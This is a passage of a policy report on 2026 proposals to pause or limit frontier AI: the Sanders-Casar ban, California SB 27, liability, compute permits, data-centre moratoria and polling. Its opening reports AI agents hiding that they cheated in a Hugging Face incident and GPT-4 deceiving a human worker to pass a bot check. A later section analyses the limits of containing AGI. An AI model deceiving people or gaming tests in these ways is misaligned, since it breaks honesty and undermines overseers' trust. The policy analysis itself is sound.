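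Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) names three more traits: deceiving humans, modifying one's own functions, and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Deception is easy to show. The agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to hide their cheating, and during testing in 2023 even GPT-4 told an online worker that it had a vision impairment to get help passing a test meant to block bots. Whether current agents can modify their own functions depends on how the phrase is read. They can already rewrite their stored instructions and the software around them, but they normally cannot change their own weights. The weapons trait is the hardest to judge, for the reasons Righetti gave about biology tests.

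So the best current models would break the proposed law on three counts, and perhaps on all five. The temporary pause would be almost redundant, because the precursor clause would ban the leading models indefinitely. Read literally, the clause would also apply to anyone who had downloaded an open model with one of these traits, even if they had never trained a model, because they would possess a banned system.

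Reason bases its main criticism on this clause, arguing that the bill would ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. It quotes the sponsors' statement that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". The general objection is weak, because laws against possessing plutonium or unlicensed explosives also punish people before anyone gets hurt. The clause's vagueness is a stronger objection, because American courts can strike down a criminal law that does not tell ordinary people what it forbids, and almost any improvement in AI "could lead to" superintelligence.

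Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke of the medical breakthroughs AI could bring. The pause would not affect simple systems, but a hospital that relied on a frontier model might lose it. According to the sponsors' summary, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which might allow the hospital to keep its model. But some dangerous capabilities are hard to separate from useful ones. The ability to find security flaws, for example, is useful for both fixing and exploiting them.

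The drafters could fix the clause by attaching a measurement to each trait. For example, they could prohibit a system that makes a research team more than three times as productive in a controlled trial. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because of AI's own contribution to research. That acceleration would fall below such a limit, and a company could tell when it was approaching the limit.

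### Penalties, and how long the pause might last

People who violated the act could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Reason objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. In American law, people act recklessly when they knowingly disregard a serious risk. Developers know they cannot fully predict a model's abilities before training it, so a prosecutor could call almost any frontier training run reckless. The threat of prosecution would deter companies very effectively, but it would also frighten engineers whose work posed little danger.

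Companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, which usually means dissolving a firm or ending its right to do business. States charter most American corporations, but the bill would require any company that built or sold advanced AI to hold a charter from the new department, so the federal government could revoke it.

The pause would begin immediately and apply to systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, the same threshold PauseAI uses. It would end when the Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Developers would then submit plans before starting work on a model and obtain final approval before releasing it to the public.

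The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gives a rough idea of how long that might take. Congress created the bureau in July 2010, it opened a year later, and it issued its first major mortgage rules in January 2013. On the same timetable, a new AI department would end the pause after two and a half years. A president could end it sooner by rushing out weak rules, or prolong it by leaving a few posts empty. The bill would be less open to either tactic if it tied the end of the pause to a test of the rules rather than to the department's staffing.

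### Objections to acting alone

Some people who take the danger seriously oppose the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for pushing Congress to act but declined to endorse the ban and called for "a more measured approach". Earlier that month, he had urged Trump and Xi to make an enforceable, verifiable deal. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, agreed that the country needs an AI agency and might need a temporary pause lasting years, but rejected a permanent, unilateral US ban.

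Some people in the technology industry object to even a temporary pause without an international agreement. Casar replied that companies in other industries do not get to set safety rules according to their own tolerance for risk. This is a good argument for regulation, but it does not address the worry that China would pull ahead. If the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, as Scher and colleagues estimated, a pause of two and a half years would leave China ahead for most of that time.

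The bill partly answers this objection by committing the United States to seek agreements against superintelligence and to use export controls to prevent its development abroad. The new department would work on this with the State Department. But the domestic pause would start whether or not the talks succeeded. The sponsors could meet much of the objection and keep most of what they want by requiring Congress to vote again after six months if China had not joined.

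The bill has some support inside the industry. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, endorsed it, according to Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). It is still unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, which has struggled to agree on much weaker rules, and it had not become law by early December.

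### Banning only recursive self-improvement

In November, Casar began to promote a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI). After posting "Ban RSI" on X, Casar told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against it would be an important priority in the next Congress and might attract Republicans. Asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to the existing bill, which according to Reason mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it.

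Automated AI research is difficult to define in law because AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies. A total ban on using AI for AI research would force them to give up ordinary programming tools. If the law banned only research without any human involvement, a company could comply by having one employee approve everything with little scrutiny. Limiting the resources that go into the research is a more promising approach.

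Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, is a California bill from December 2026 that would restrict large AI developers. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes its two main rules. The first would cap the share of a developer's computing power that goes to frontier research, including training, experiments and AI agents. The second would require a waiting period, like the one Amodei proposed, before a company could use a new or altered frontier model to improve frontier AI. During the wait, the company could still train the model, sell access to it and use it for safety work. Both rules would apply from April 2027 to companies that had spent over $1 billion on frontier research in the past year. The draft leaves the size of the cap and the length of the wait blank.

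Suppose a company devotes 60 per cent of its computing power to research and a legal cap allows only 30 per cent. If the company's total computing power doubles every year, its researchers will have as much as before after 12 months. They will remain a year behind where they would have been without the cap, and the gap will grow only if lawmakers lower the cap further. The company could also sell the computing power it had withdrawn from research and use the income to buy more chips.

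Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors, but they call a gain of about a year quite optimistic. Both rules exempt models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a new model below that limit may already do research better than an older, larger one. Companies might also let start-ups do the research for them. Independent checks on how companies allocate computing power would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap. The first two problems are easy to correct in a draft. Even a delay of a few months would be more than any American law has achieved.

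### Laws that require disclosure

Existing state laws require much less of companies. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois went further with SB 315. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of these companies. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress.

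| Law or proposal | What developers must do | Can the government stop a model? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | No |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Undergo an independent audit every year from 2028 | No |
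| Anthropic's draft | Undergo evaluation, by evaluators who need no licence | Only by showing a court that catastrophe is imminent |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Submit plans before development and get approval before release | Yes, it stays off the market until approved |

The last column shows who has the burden of proof. Anthropic's draft would require officials to convince a judge that a catastrophe was close, using evidence held mostly by the company. The Sanders-Casar bill would instead require the company to convince officials. When nobody is sure how dangerous a model is, development would therefore continue under Anthropic's draft and stop under the Sanders-Casar bill.

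No evidence suggests that the disclosure laws have slowed frontier training. The RAISE Act covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation, less than a day's revenue for any company it covers. But these laws could make stronger ones possible. Auditors learn how to inspect a frontier company, legislators get facts to act on from incident reports, and anyone who sues a company can cite the published promises it broke. In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered the state to speed up a law on independent oversight of AI companies.

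Proposals in Congress vary widely in strictness. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have a federal agency write standards for deploying AI agents safely, but Common Dreams notes that companies could ignore them. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) is stricter and has sponsors from both parties, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal. It would set up a testing programme for advanced AI at the Department of Energy.

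Congress could also override state laws on AI. Many proposals to do so would spare "generally applicable" laws. LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* says experts cannot agree on what that term means. It is at least supposed to mean laws that do not single out AI. SB 53 and SB 27 both do, so they would be vulnerable. The ordinary rules under which injured people sue companies would be more likely to survive, which is one reason for advocates to take an interest in them.

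### Making developers pay for harm

If developers had to pay for the damage their models cause, they would have a reason to test longer and to avoid building what they could not control. Officials would not have to choose a FLOP limit. But a company cannot pay out more than it has. If a company worth $200 billion trains a model with a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, the expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's expected payout is at most $2 billion.

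Expected harm = 1% × $10 trillion = $100 billion

Expected payment = 1% × $200 billion = $2 billion

The company therefore bears only a fiftieth of the expected cost. If everyone dies, nobody sues at all.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts add punitive damages when a small accident could have been a catastrophe. If a $10 million accident had a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming a $10 trillion disaster, the court would add $1 billion. The Hugging Face incident, which did little damage, would suit this approach. One obstacle is that expert witnesses would dispute the probability. Another is that the US Supreme Court has said punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual loss, which would usually limit them to less than $100 million in this example.

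The decline of small aircraft manufacturing in the United States is evidence that liability can shrink an industry. American manufacturers shipped almost 18,000 small planes in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994, and Cessna stopped making piston-engined planes in 1986. Lawsuits were one cause, along with recession and the cost of fuel. Congress then barred most claims over planes more than 18 years old, and Cessna resumed production. AI companies have far more money than the aircraft makers had to lobby for similar protection.

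Lawsuits over AI have so far changed products rather than training. After families sued Character.AI over the suicides of teenagers, the company barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots in late 2025. The ban may well have protected children, but it did not delay a more capable model. Lawsuits will soon get a wider test in the EU, where countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt product liability rules that cover software and do not require victims to prove negligence.

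For AI Safety Camp's 2025 course on legal liability, a team designed modules that identify legal weak points where organisations use AI in high-stakes sectors, show who is involved, and propose ways to divide responsibility among them. The team reasons that clear responsibility discourages reckless deployment, and hopes to reach policymakers, lawyers and researchers. The camp has reported no lawsuit or rule that resulted from the course. The course concentrates on deployment, where a hospital or bank may have to pay instead of the developer. Such liability would slow the adoption of AI more than its development, and would not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research. The course would serve a pause better if it taught lawyers how to trace harm back to decisions about training.

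### Copyright and personal data

Frontier developers train their models on enormous amounts of text that other people wrote. If a court ordered them to stop using it, they would have to buy licences, find other data or delay the next model. The largest payment so far suggests they would choose to pay. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over roughly 480,000 pirated books. The company had just raised $13 billion in a single funding round, and it continued to train models after the settlement.

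A rough calculation shows why the price could still matter. A typical book contains perhaps 130,000 tokens, so the books came to about 62 billion tokens and the settlement cost 2.4 cents for each. At that rate, a training set of 15 trillion tokens would cost

15 × 10¹² × $0.024 = $360 billion

Courts are unlikely to value a forum post as highly as a published book, and the settlement was for piracy rather than training. The judge in that case, William Alsup, had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, which American law permits without the author's consent. Other judges may disagree, but companies depend less on authors than they used to because they increasingly train models on tasks with checkable answers and on text generated by other models. Expensive licences would also favour the richest developers over their smaller rivals.

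Judges and regulators can impose stronger remedies than damages. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app, delete facial recognition algorithms it had developed from users' pictures without proper consent. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023 over its handling of personal data. The service returned after OpenAI changed some of its privacy controls. An order to delete a frontier model would harm a company far more than a fine, but the order would have to survive years of appeals, and the company would probably have replaced the model by then.

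Ellen cited AI Safety Camp's earlier legal project, a policy paper, as an example of direct action. Taking millions of people's work and personal data without asking fits Ellen's idea of a mass violation of a civil right better than most complaints about AI. Such research can attract artists and privacy advocates who have no opinion about superintelligence, though fair payment might satisfy them without slowing frontier development.

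### Freezing data centres

Six months before the superintelligence bill, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which went to the U.S. Senate commerce committee on 25 March. It would stop the building or upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation that "expressly terminates the moratorium" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*). It would also forbid exports of advanced chips to countries without comparable protections, which would make it harder for companies to build abroad.

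The exit condition would give AI companies that now oppose regulation a reason to lobby for a law. These companies currently benefit when Congress does nothing, but under a moratorium, inaction would cost them money every day. The risk is that the law they get would be weak.

Suppose, for illustration, that the computation in the largest training runs would otherwise grow fourfold a year, while better algorithms triple what each operation achieves. Together they multiply a model's effective computation by 12 a year. If a freeze stopped the hardware growth, only the threefold gain would remain, and progress that would have taken two years would take about four and a half. Companies could shorten the delay by moving chips from serving customers to training, and it would also be shorter if AI systems speed up the discovery of better algorithms. The delay would be longer if algorithms improve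 mainly through large experiments, because a shortage of chips would slow that improvement too.

A freeze would create less compute overhang than a pause on training alone, but it would hurt many more people. Reason's *AI relies on data centers* (2026) argues that AI companies make money only by selling something worth more to customers than its price, so ordinary Americans would lose along with the owners. The argument holds for customers, but the price of a chatbot does not include the risk to everyone else.

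Some evidence suggests that opponents can stop individual data centres. Data Center Watch, a research project of the security firm 10a Labs, counted $64 billion of American projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed up to March 2025. That figure overstates the effect on AI development, because a company that loses one site can usually find another. A national law would rule out other sites in the country, and opposition to data centres already unites Sanders and Steve Bannon, as Axios pointed out. But residents who object to noise or electricity bills may accept a quieter building with its own power station, where a company could train a frontier model just as well.

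## Modelling control limits, permits and the path to a treaty

Legislators who want to limit AI have to guess at things nobody has measured, such as how much harder a more complex system is to control, how fast governments react to harm, and how large a fine would stop a company from cheating. Teams at AI Safety Camp have tried to formalize each of these questions.

### How fast does the cost of control grow?

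Ellen's view that nobody can make AGI safe draws on the work of Forrest Landry, who argues that no control system could contain AGI's effects on the world and that these effects would eventually make conditions lethal for people. In the camp's 2025 round, Ellen led a project to express the first half of that argument mathematically. Landry supervised the project, and Sandberg led the research.

According to *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability*, the project's proposal, Landry had already set out his reasoning in computer programs and precise analytical language, but not in a form other researchers could check. Explaining it to Sandberg took eight hours of conversation. The organisers acknowledged that nobody had yet stated the result as a theorem in mathematical notation, and hoped to draft at least one paper by April 2025.

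Sandberg proposed to represent both the AGI and its control system as functions on strings of 0s and 1s. Each function has a circuit complexity, roughly the number of elementary logical operations it takes to compute, and a "hashiness", which is how much it mixes information. The term comes from hash functions, which scramble their input so thoroughly that changing one character changes the whole result. The researchers would then ask when a control system can find a rule that keeps the AGI's output within a desired set.

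An invented example shows why it matters how lethal outputs are mixed with safe ones. Suppose an AI system's outputs are strings of 20 bits, and one string in 1,024 is lethal. If the lethal strings are those that begin with ten 1s, a controller only has to check ten bits. If they are scattered without any pattern, it needs a list of all 1,024 lethal strings. With 40-bit outputs and the same share of lethal strings, the ten-bit check still works, but the list grows to more than a billion entries.

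The policy implications depend on which of these cases real AI systems resemble. If oversight takes 5 per cent of a system's computing power and grows in proportion to complexity, a system ten times as complex, using ten times the computing power, will still need 5 per cent for oversight. If oversight grows with the square of complexity, the share rises to 50 per cent. If it grows exponentially, oversight soon requires more computing power than is practical.

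The team did not determine whether to expect linear growth, exponential growth or an abrupt jump. AI Safety Camp's summary describes the project as a first, exploratory step towards identifying the important parameters. The summary reports no theorem, and the planned paper does not seem to have appeared.

### From a toy model to a real AI

Ellen and Landry need several further assumptions to apply the model to real AI. They define AGI as machinery that can do all the work needed to maintain itself. Today a factory that poisoned too many people would lose its workers and suppliers, so the economy keeps factories tolerably safe even when nobody plans it. AGI would not need workers, so only deliberate control mechanisms would be left to keep it safe. This follows from the definition, though people could avoid the problem by never letting a system become self-sufficient.

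They also assume that the controller must be simpler than the system it controls. This is plausible if that system includes all the AGI's effects on its surroundings, as it does in Ellen's argument for a permanent ban.

The remaining assumptions are conjectures. One is that lethal and harmless outputs are closely mixed, as in the scattered list. Another is that the possible interactions among an AI system's parts grow faster than any controller's ability to track them. A system with 100 parts has 4,950 possible pairs, and one with 200 parts has 19,900, about four times as many. But engineers deliberately prevent most interactions. A chip has billions of transistors, and each connects directly to only a few others. Ellen and Landry would have to show that engineers could not limit the interactions within AGI in a similar way, or could not keep them limited.

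A complete theorem about containment would not establish that AGI will kill everyone. That conclusion also requires showing that changes in the machinery would converge on conditions lethal to organic life, which the proposal leaves for later work. Ellen's estimate of a more than 99 per cent chance of extinction therefore depends on a claim the project did not try to prove.

### Objections to impossibility claims

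Mathematicians have already proved some limits on control. Rice's theorem shows that no single procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given behavioural property. One sceptical reader expected the hashiness project to prove something similar. Ellen agreed that such theorems show some limits to control, but wanted the new model to show more.

Rice's theorem rules out a general method for checking every program, but a company needs only one safe design. Programmers can prove that a particular program behaves correctly if they write it with the proof in mind. Today's neural networks are not built this way, so critics of this argument against AI safety cannot claim that AI is safe either, though better methods could change that.

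Definitions can also make impossibility too easy to prove. Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* argues that complete control is unattainable, and defines complete control as full predictability of an AI's actions and total adherence to safety requirements. Nobody has that much control over an aeroplane or a hospital. This result would matter for policy only if anything less than complete control led to disaster.

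Ellen answers that small failures accumulate. If the risk of catastrophe is a constant 0.1 per cent each year, the chance of at least one in 1,000 years is 63 per cent, and over a long enough time it approaches certainty. But the risk need not stay constant. If it were 1 per cent over the first decade as a whole and halved in each later decade, the total would never reach 2 per cent. To show that disaster is inevitable, Ellen and Landry would have to prove that control cannot improve fast enough to keep the total small, and this is the step that most needs mathematics.

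According to the discussion of *The Control Problem Unsolved or Unsolvable*, a physicist suggested that very good error correction would solve the problem. Error correction is powerful. If a computer stores three copies of a bit, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, and uses the majority value, the chance of error falls to about 0.03 per cent. The reply was that people with backgrounds in pure mathematics or physics often overlook what error correction involves in practice. That seems right but incomplete. The majority vote works because all three copies are supposed to match, but nobody has a correct copy of the world to compare with an AGI's effects.

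Another weakness of the toy model is that a controller may not need a list of every lethal output. It could instead test each action the AI proposes and block it if necessary. The effort required would then depend on how hard it is to recognise a harmful action, however scrambled the process that produced it. Ellen and Landry can reply that an action's remote consequences may be impossible to recognise in time. In that case, the team would need to measure the hashiness of the world, which would matter more than the hashiness of the AI.

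The proposal asked participants not to look for flaws until they understood the model, so that they wouldn't attack a distorted version of it. That is reasonable for a collaborator who has months to study it, but a legislator or donor can't be expected to accept a conclusion on those terms. Some alignment researchers have dismissed Landry's argument outright, and Ellen complained that they had not shown which step failed. Outsiders can't settle the dispute until there is a published theorem with clear premises.

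The question is worth funding even if we don't assume the answer is "impossible". A curve showing how the resources needed for oversight rise with complexity would help governments decide where to cap AI systems, and would be useful even to people who expect alignment to succeed.

### How harm becomes regulation

After working on the limits of control, Will Petillo's team planned in the 2026 round to model routes to an international treaty pausing AI development and to give PauseAI and its allies strategic advice. The team published a model, its documentation and an account of how they built it.

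The model uses system dynamics, which represents a system as stocks and flows. A stock is a quantity that grows or shrinks, like water in a bath, and a flow changes it. Users set the rates of flow, and software plots how the stocks change over time. Petillo's team gave the model three layers. "Reality" contains the technology and the market. It feeds into "perception", which covers present and future harms. Perception feeds into "response", where industry influence, activism and public concern shape national and international rules. Those rules restrict what happens in the reality layer.

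Four feedback loops run through the layers.

| Loop | How it works | Effect on AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Better AI attracts investment and supplies tools for building still better AI | Speeds it up |
| Safety research | Stronger models help safety researchers, but also need more control | May keep it controllable |
| Public grievance | Present harm and fear of future harm anger the public, and governments respond with rules | Slows it down |
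| Political struggle | Activists help turn harm into regulation, while vested interests obstruct it | Depends on who is stronger |

The team started with plain-English stories about cause and effect. Some members checked these against published research while others drew them as maps, and the whole team then turned the maps into calculations. Having to specify each link exposed assumptions that nobody had examined.

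The team's main finding is that there are many steps between harm and regulation, and each one weakens or delays the response. An incident may stay secret, experts may lose hope of changing anything, or lobbyists may persuade officials that voluntary promises are enough. The team therefore thinks modest transparency laws could matter a good deal if they help governments react faster to later incidents. It cites the Hawley-Blumenthal bill for a federal testing programme as an example.

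The team also looked at what might amplify the signal. The public might react more strongly than an incident alone would justify, or a politician might act before voters demanded it. Either could offset losses elsewhere, though a law passed in a panic may restrict the wrong thing.

### A worked version of the capacity-limiter model

Petillo's team also built a much smaller model of a growing capacity and a limiter that increases to close the gap between them. The outcome depends on how quickly the gap turns into more limitation, compared with how quickly capacity accelerates. If the limiter responds more slowly, capacity grows exponentially. If the rates are equal, capacity grows linearly, and if the limiter responds faster, capacity levels off.

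The following equations are a reconstruction from the team's description, not its own code, but they reproduce all three outcomes. Let *C* be capacity and *L* the limit, both in arbitrary units:

Growth of *C* per year = *a* × (*C* − *L*)

Growth of *L* per year = *k* × (*C* − *L*)

Subtracting one line from the other shows that the gap grows at the rate *a* − *k*. If *k* is smaller than *a*, the gap widens exponentially. If they are equal, the gap stays constant, so capacity rises by the same amount every year. If *k* is larger, the gap closes and growth stops.

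Suppose capacity starts at 1, the limit starts at 0, and *a* is 0.5.

| Response rate *k* | *C* after 5 years | *C* after 10 years | *C* after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6.0 | 23 | 296 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 11 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

When *k* is larger than *a* and the limit starts at 0, the final level is the starting capacity multiplied by *k* ÷ (*k* − *a*). With *k* = 1 and *a* = 0.5, the final level is 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2 times the starting capacity.

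Suppose the response begins two years late. Capacity grows unchecked to about 2.7, then doubles to about 5.4 under the same formula. The delay leaves capacity permanently almost three times as high, even though the government responds just as strongly once it starts.

Losing some of the signal along the way can be worse than delay, because capacity may never level off. Suppose a government would respond at *k* = 1 if nothing were lost, but news of harm has to pass through five steps. If each step passes on 90 per cent of the signal, *k* falls to 0.59 and capacity levels off at about 6.5. If each passes on 80 per cent, *k* falls to 0.33, below *a*, and capacity never levels off. Amplifying the signal by a factor of 1.6 at one step, while the other four still pass on 80 per cent, would raise *k* to about 0.66, and capacity would level off again.

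A permanent lag is also more dangerous than a late start. If regulators always respond to the gap as it was some time ago, the system with *a* = 0.5 and *k* = 1 settles only if the lag is shorter than about 1.2 years. With a longer lag, regulators first do too little and then too much, in ever wider swings. Real AI capability would not shrink as it does in those swings, because developers don't forget how to build a model. But the result shows that a strong response can fail if it always relies on out-of-date information.

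The equations treat *a* and *k* as fixed, which makes the position of any government that gets ahead look better than it is. Recursive self-improvement would raise *a*, and a richer industry could lobby to lower *k*. If *a* rose above *k* after growth had almost stopped, the small remaining gap would start to widen again.

### The missing sensitivity analysis

The larger model has many more settings, and Petillo's team did not test systematically how much its results depend on them. The team left this sensitivity analysis for later because it had limited time and tools.

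The reconstructed small model shows why that matters. With *a* still at 0.5, cutting *k* by a tenth from 2 to 1.8 raises the final level only slightly, from 1.33 to 1.38, but cutting it by a tenth from 0.6 to 0.54 raises the final level from 6 to 13.5. An activist deciding whether faster incident reporting is worth paying for needs to know which situation applies, and can't work that out from the published model.

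Petillo's team regards the diagram as the main product and the simulation as a check on the diagram's consistency. The team argues that precise numbers expose uncertainty, whereas critics often complain that such models make vague ideas look settled. This defence is sensible, and the exercise plainly taught its participants something. But the team also suggests that the speed and transparency of incident response are among the model's most influential variables, which only a sensitivity analysis could show.

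The team also revised the model's logic when it produced results they found implausible. Modellers commonly do this, but it means a plausible output is no evidence that the model is right. Two of the model's simplifications matter for a treaty. It represents incidents as a steady rate, but one shocking accident might persuade governments to negotiate when a series of small ones had not. It also measures capability on a scale where 1 means full AGI, and many of its assumptions no longer hold at that point, which is when a treaty would matter most. The findings are about regulation in general, and none estimates how likely a treaty is or what would make rival governments sign one.

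### A market in permits for training

Joel Christoph, an economist and a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, asked whether governments could limit large training runs by selling permits if they couldn't see everything companies did. In Christoph's proposed simulation for the 2026 round, AI developers and cloud providers would decide what to train, what to report and whether to cheat, knowing that an auditor might catch them. The team would compare auctions, free allocation and mixtures of the two. It planned to publish the code, a short paper and a checklist for regulators, but none of these seems to have appeared by early December.

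Christoph (2026) set out the underlying idea in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, while the project was running. A regulator would cap the total computation for high-stakes training runs and issue permits for that amount, which companies could trade. The number of permits a company needed for a given run would depend on how independent evaluators rated the company's safeguards. Revenue from auctioning permits could pay for auditors and testing facilities in poorer countries.

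Christoph's model is the European Union's carbon market, which began in 2005 with too many permits and a price crash. Regulators later tightened the cap, and emissions under the scheme have fallen by roughly 47 per cent. Recession and subsidies for renewable energy also contributed to that fall, so the figure does not measure the effect of trading alone.

A full pause would allow no permits for frontier training, so there would be nothing to trade. A permit market would better suit a slowdown, or the end of a pause, when governments raise the limit in steps. It would also need two rules that carbon markets don't need.

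One possible addition to a tradable permit scheme is a ceiling on each training run. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, but one enormous training run may be far more dangerous than ten ordinary ones. Without a ceiling, if ten companies each had permits for 10²⁶ FLOP, one of them could buy the others' permits and train a single model with 10²⁷ FLOP.

The other is a way to stop good safety ratings from increasing the total amount of training allowed. Suppose a company with strong safeguards needs only half a permit for each unit of computation. If every company earned that rating, together they could do twice as much training under the same cap. That might be acceptable if the ratings were reliable, but tests that models can distinguish from ordinary use are a poor basis for doubling the limit.

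### Giving permits away or selling them

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, explain the two usual ways of distributing free permits. Under "grandfathering", a company's allowance is a fraction of what it used in the past:

Allowance = reduction factor × past use

If permits covered 0.8 times a company's computation in the previous year, a company that had used 10²⁶ FLOP would get permits for 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a start-up with no history would get none. Companies that expected this rule would have a reason to use more computation before it took effect, which is the opposite of what pause advocates want.

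Under "benchmarking", a company's free allowance depends on how much it produces and on a standard of efficiency. Suppose the average company uses 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to answer a query, and the benchmark is 90 per cent of that. A company with average efficiency would have to improve or buy permits for the remaining tenth. But if it answered twice as many queries, its free allowance would also double, so the system rewards efficiency without capping total compute use.

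Bornstein and Bedi propose a permit system for running finished AI models, not for training them, to reduce emissions and help smaller companies compete. They prove that companies in their mathematical model would use less computation. This doesn't make the proposal a design for a pause, because algorithms that save computation also weaken any limit measured in FLOP. They cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which developed more efficient models while American export controls restricted its access to chips, as a success for efficiency incentives, but the example also suggests that limiting computation may not hold AI capability down.

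Governments that run carbon markets are moving from free allocation to auctions, according to CFA Institute's *Global Compliance Carbon Markets* (2026). Auctioning AI permits would let new companies bid and would raise public money. It would also favour the richest developers, and in a market with perhaps five serious buyers, one could hoard permits to block its rivals. A limit on how many permits each company may hold would help prevent this.

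In Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario, governments would auction tradable permits to build computing capacity and robots, and pay the revenue to citizens as a dividend. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) compares this to a tax on capital combined with a universal basic income. The permits would be harder to evade than an ordinary tax because companies would have to pay before building anything. But ownership would remain concentrated, and citizens who relied on the dividend might press the government to sell more permits.

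### When cheating pays

Whatever the allocation rule, a company that cares only about money will comply if:

chance of being caught × penalty > gain from cheating

Suppose a permit for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run costs $200 million. The regulator audits one company in five each year, and an audit uncovers a hidden run half the time. The chance of being caught is therefore 10 per cent, so the penalty must exceed $2 billion to deter a company from training without a permit.

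In this simple case, a company that hides a run gains the same $200 million whether the government sold the permits or gave them away, because it can sell the free permits it should have used. Christoph's simulation could show when this stops being true, for example when a company is short of cash or cannot find a buyer.

Imperfect monitoring also leads to fines for honest companies. If audits wrongly accuse an honest company 5 per cent of the time, it has a 1 per cent chance of a fine each year. Cheating then raises the chance of punishment by only 9 percentage points, so the penalty has to rise to about $2.2 billion to deter it. An honest company would lose an average of $22 million a year to mistaken fines. An appeal process could reduce that cost, but guilty companies would use it too.

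A tighter cap makes a permit market harder to enforce, because it raises the price of permits. If the price rose fivefold, hiding the same run would save $1 billion, and the penalty needed to deter that would be about $11 billion. Governments would need to improve monitoring as they lowered the cap, or use penalties other than fines, such as confiscating chips.

Christoph proposes random audits with penalties that escalate for repeat offenders. This could work for routine breaches, but a company that believed one secret run would give it a decisive lead would need to cheat only once. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for a regulator that would approve frontier models, recommends random or routine audits of large data centres. It also recommends licences for runs near the reporting threshold, so that companies cannot split a run between cloud providers. It calls the challenge of detecting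 illegal training "shallow", but Koopmanschap and Barten's later work on hidden chips suggests this was too optimistic.

The simulation was also meant to test banking, which lets companies save unused permits, and price collars, which keep the permit price within a set range. Both stabilize carbon markets but could undermine a limit on AI. A company that banked five years of permits could use them all on one training run, recreating the jump that critics of a pause fear from compute overhang. To keep the price below a maximum, the regulator would have to sell extra permits whenever demand was high, which is when companies are racing. To limit frontier AI, permits should expire each year, and the cap should hold whatever the price.

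## Winning public and political support

A pause of any design needs politicians to vote for it. Polls show that most Americans want AI companies to slow down and follow rules, but fewer want them to stop, and it is unclear how many would change their vote over the issue. Advocates often argue that the public already wants a pause, which is a stronger claim than these polls support.

### What people tell pollsters

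In late September 2026, the Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 American adults about the speed of AI development. Sixty-four per cent thought it was too fast and 8 per cent too slow, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). Among Democrats, 76 per cent thought it was too fast, compared with 54 per cent of Republicans. The margin of error was 2.9 points, but changing the wording of a question can shift the answers by much more.

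Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, came closer to asking about a pause. It offered four views of what US companies should do, and only 30 per cent of respondents chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Earlier polls offered fewer options. The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked about an immediate pause. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) and a Fox News poll, which Balara (2025) reported in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, each asked people to choose between a careful approach and a fast one.

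| Poll | What people could choose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | AI is developing too fast, about right or too slowly | 64% too fast |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Stop until safety can be evaluated, slow down, or two other answers | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | An immediate pause until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds in favour |
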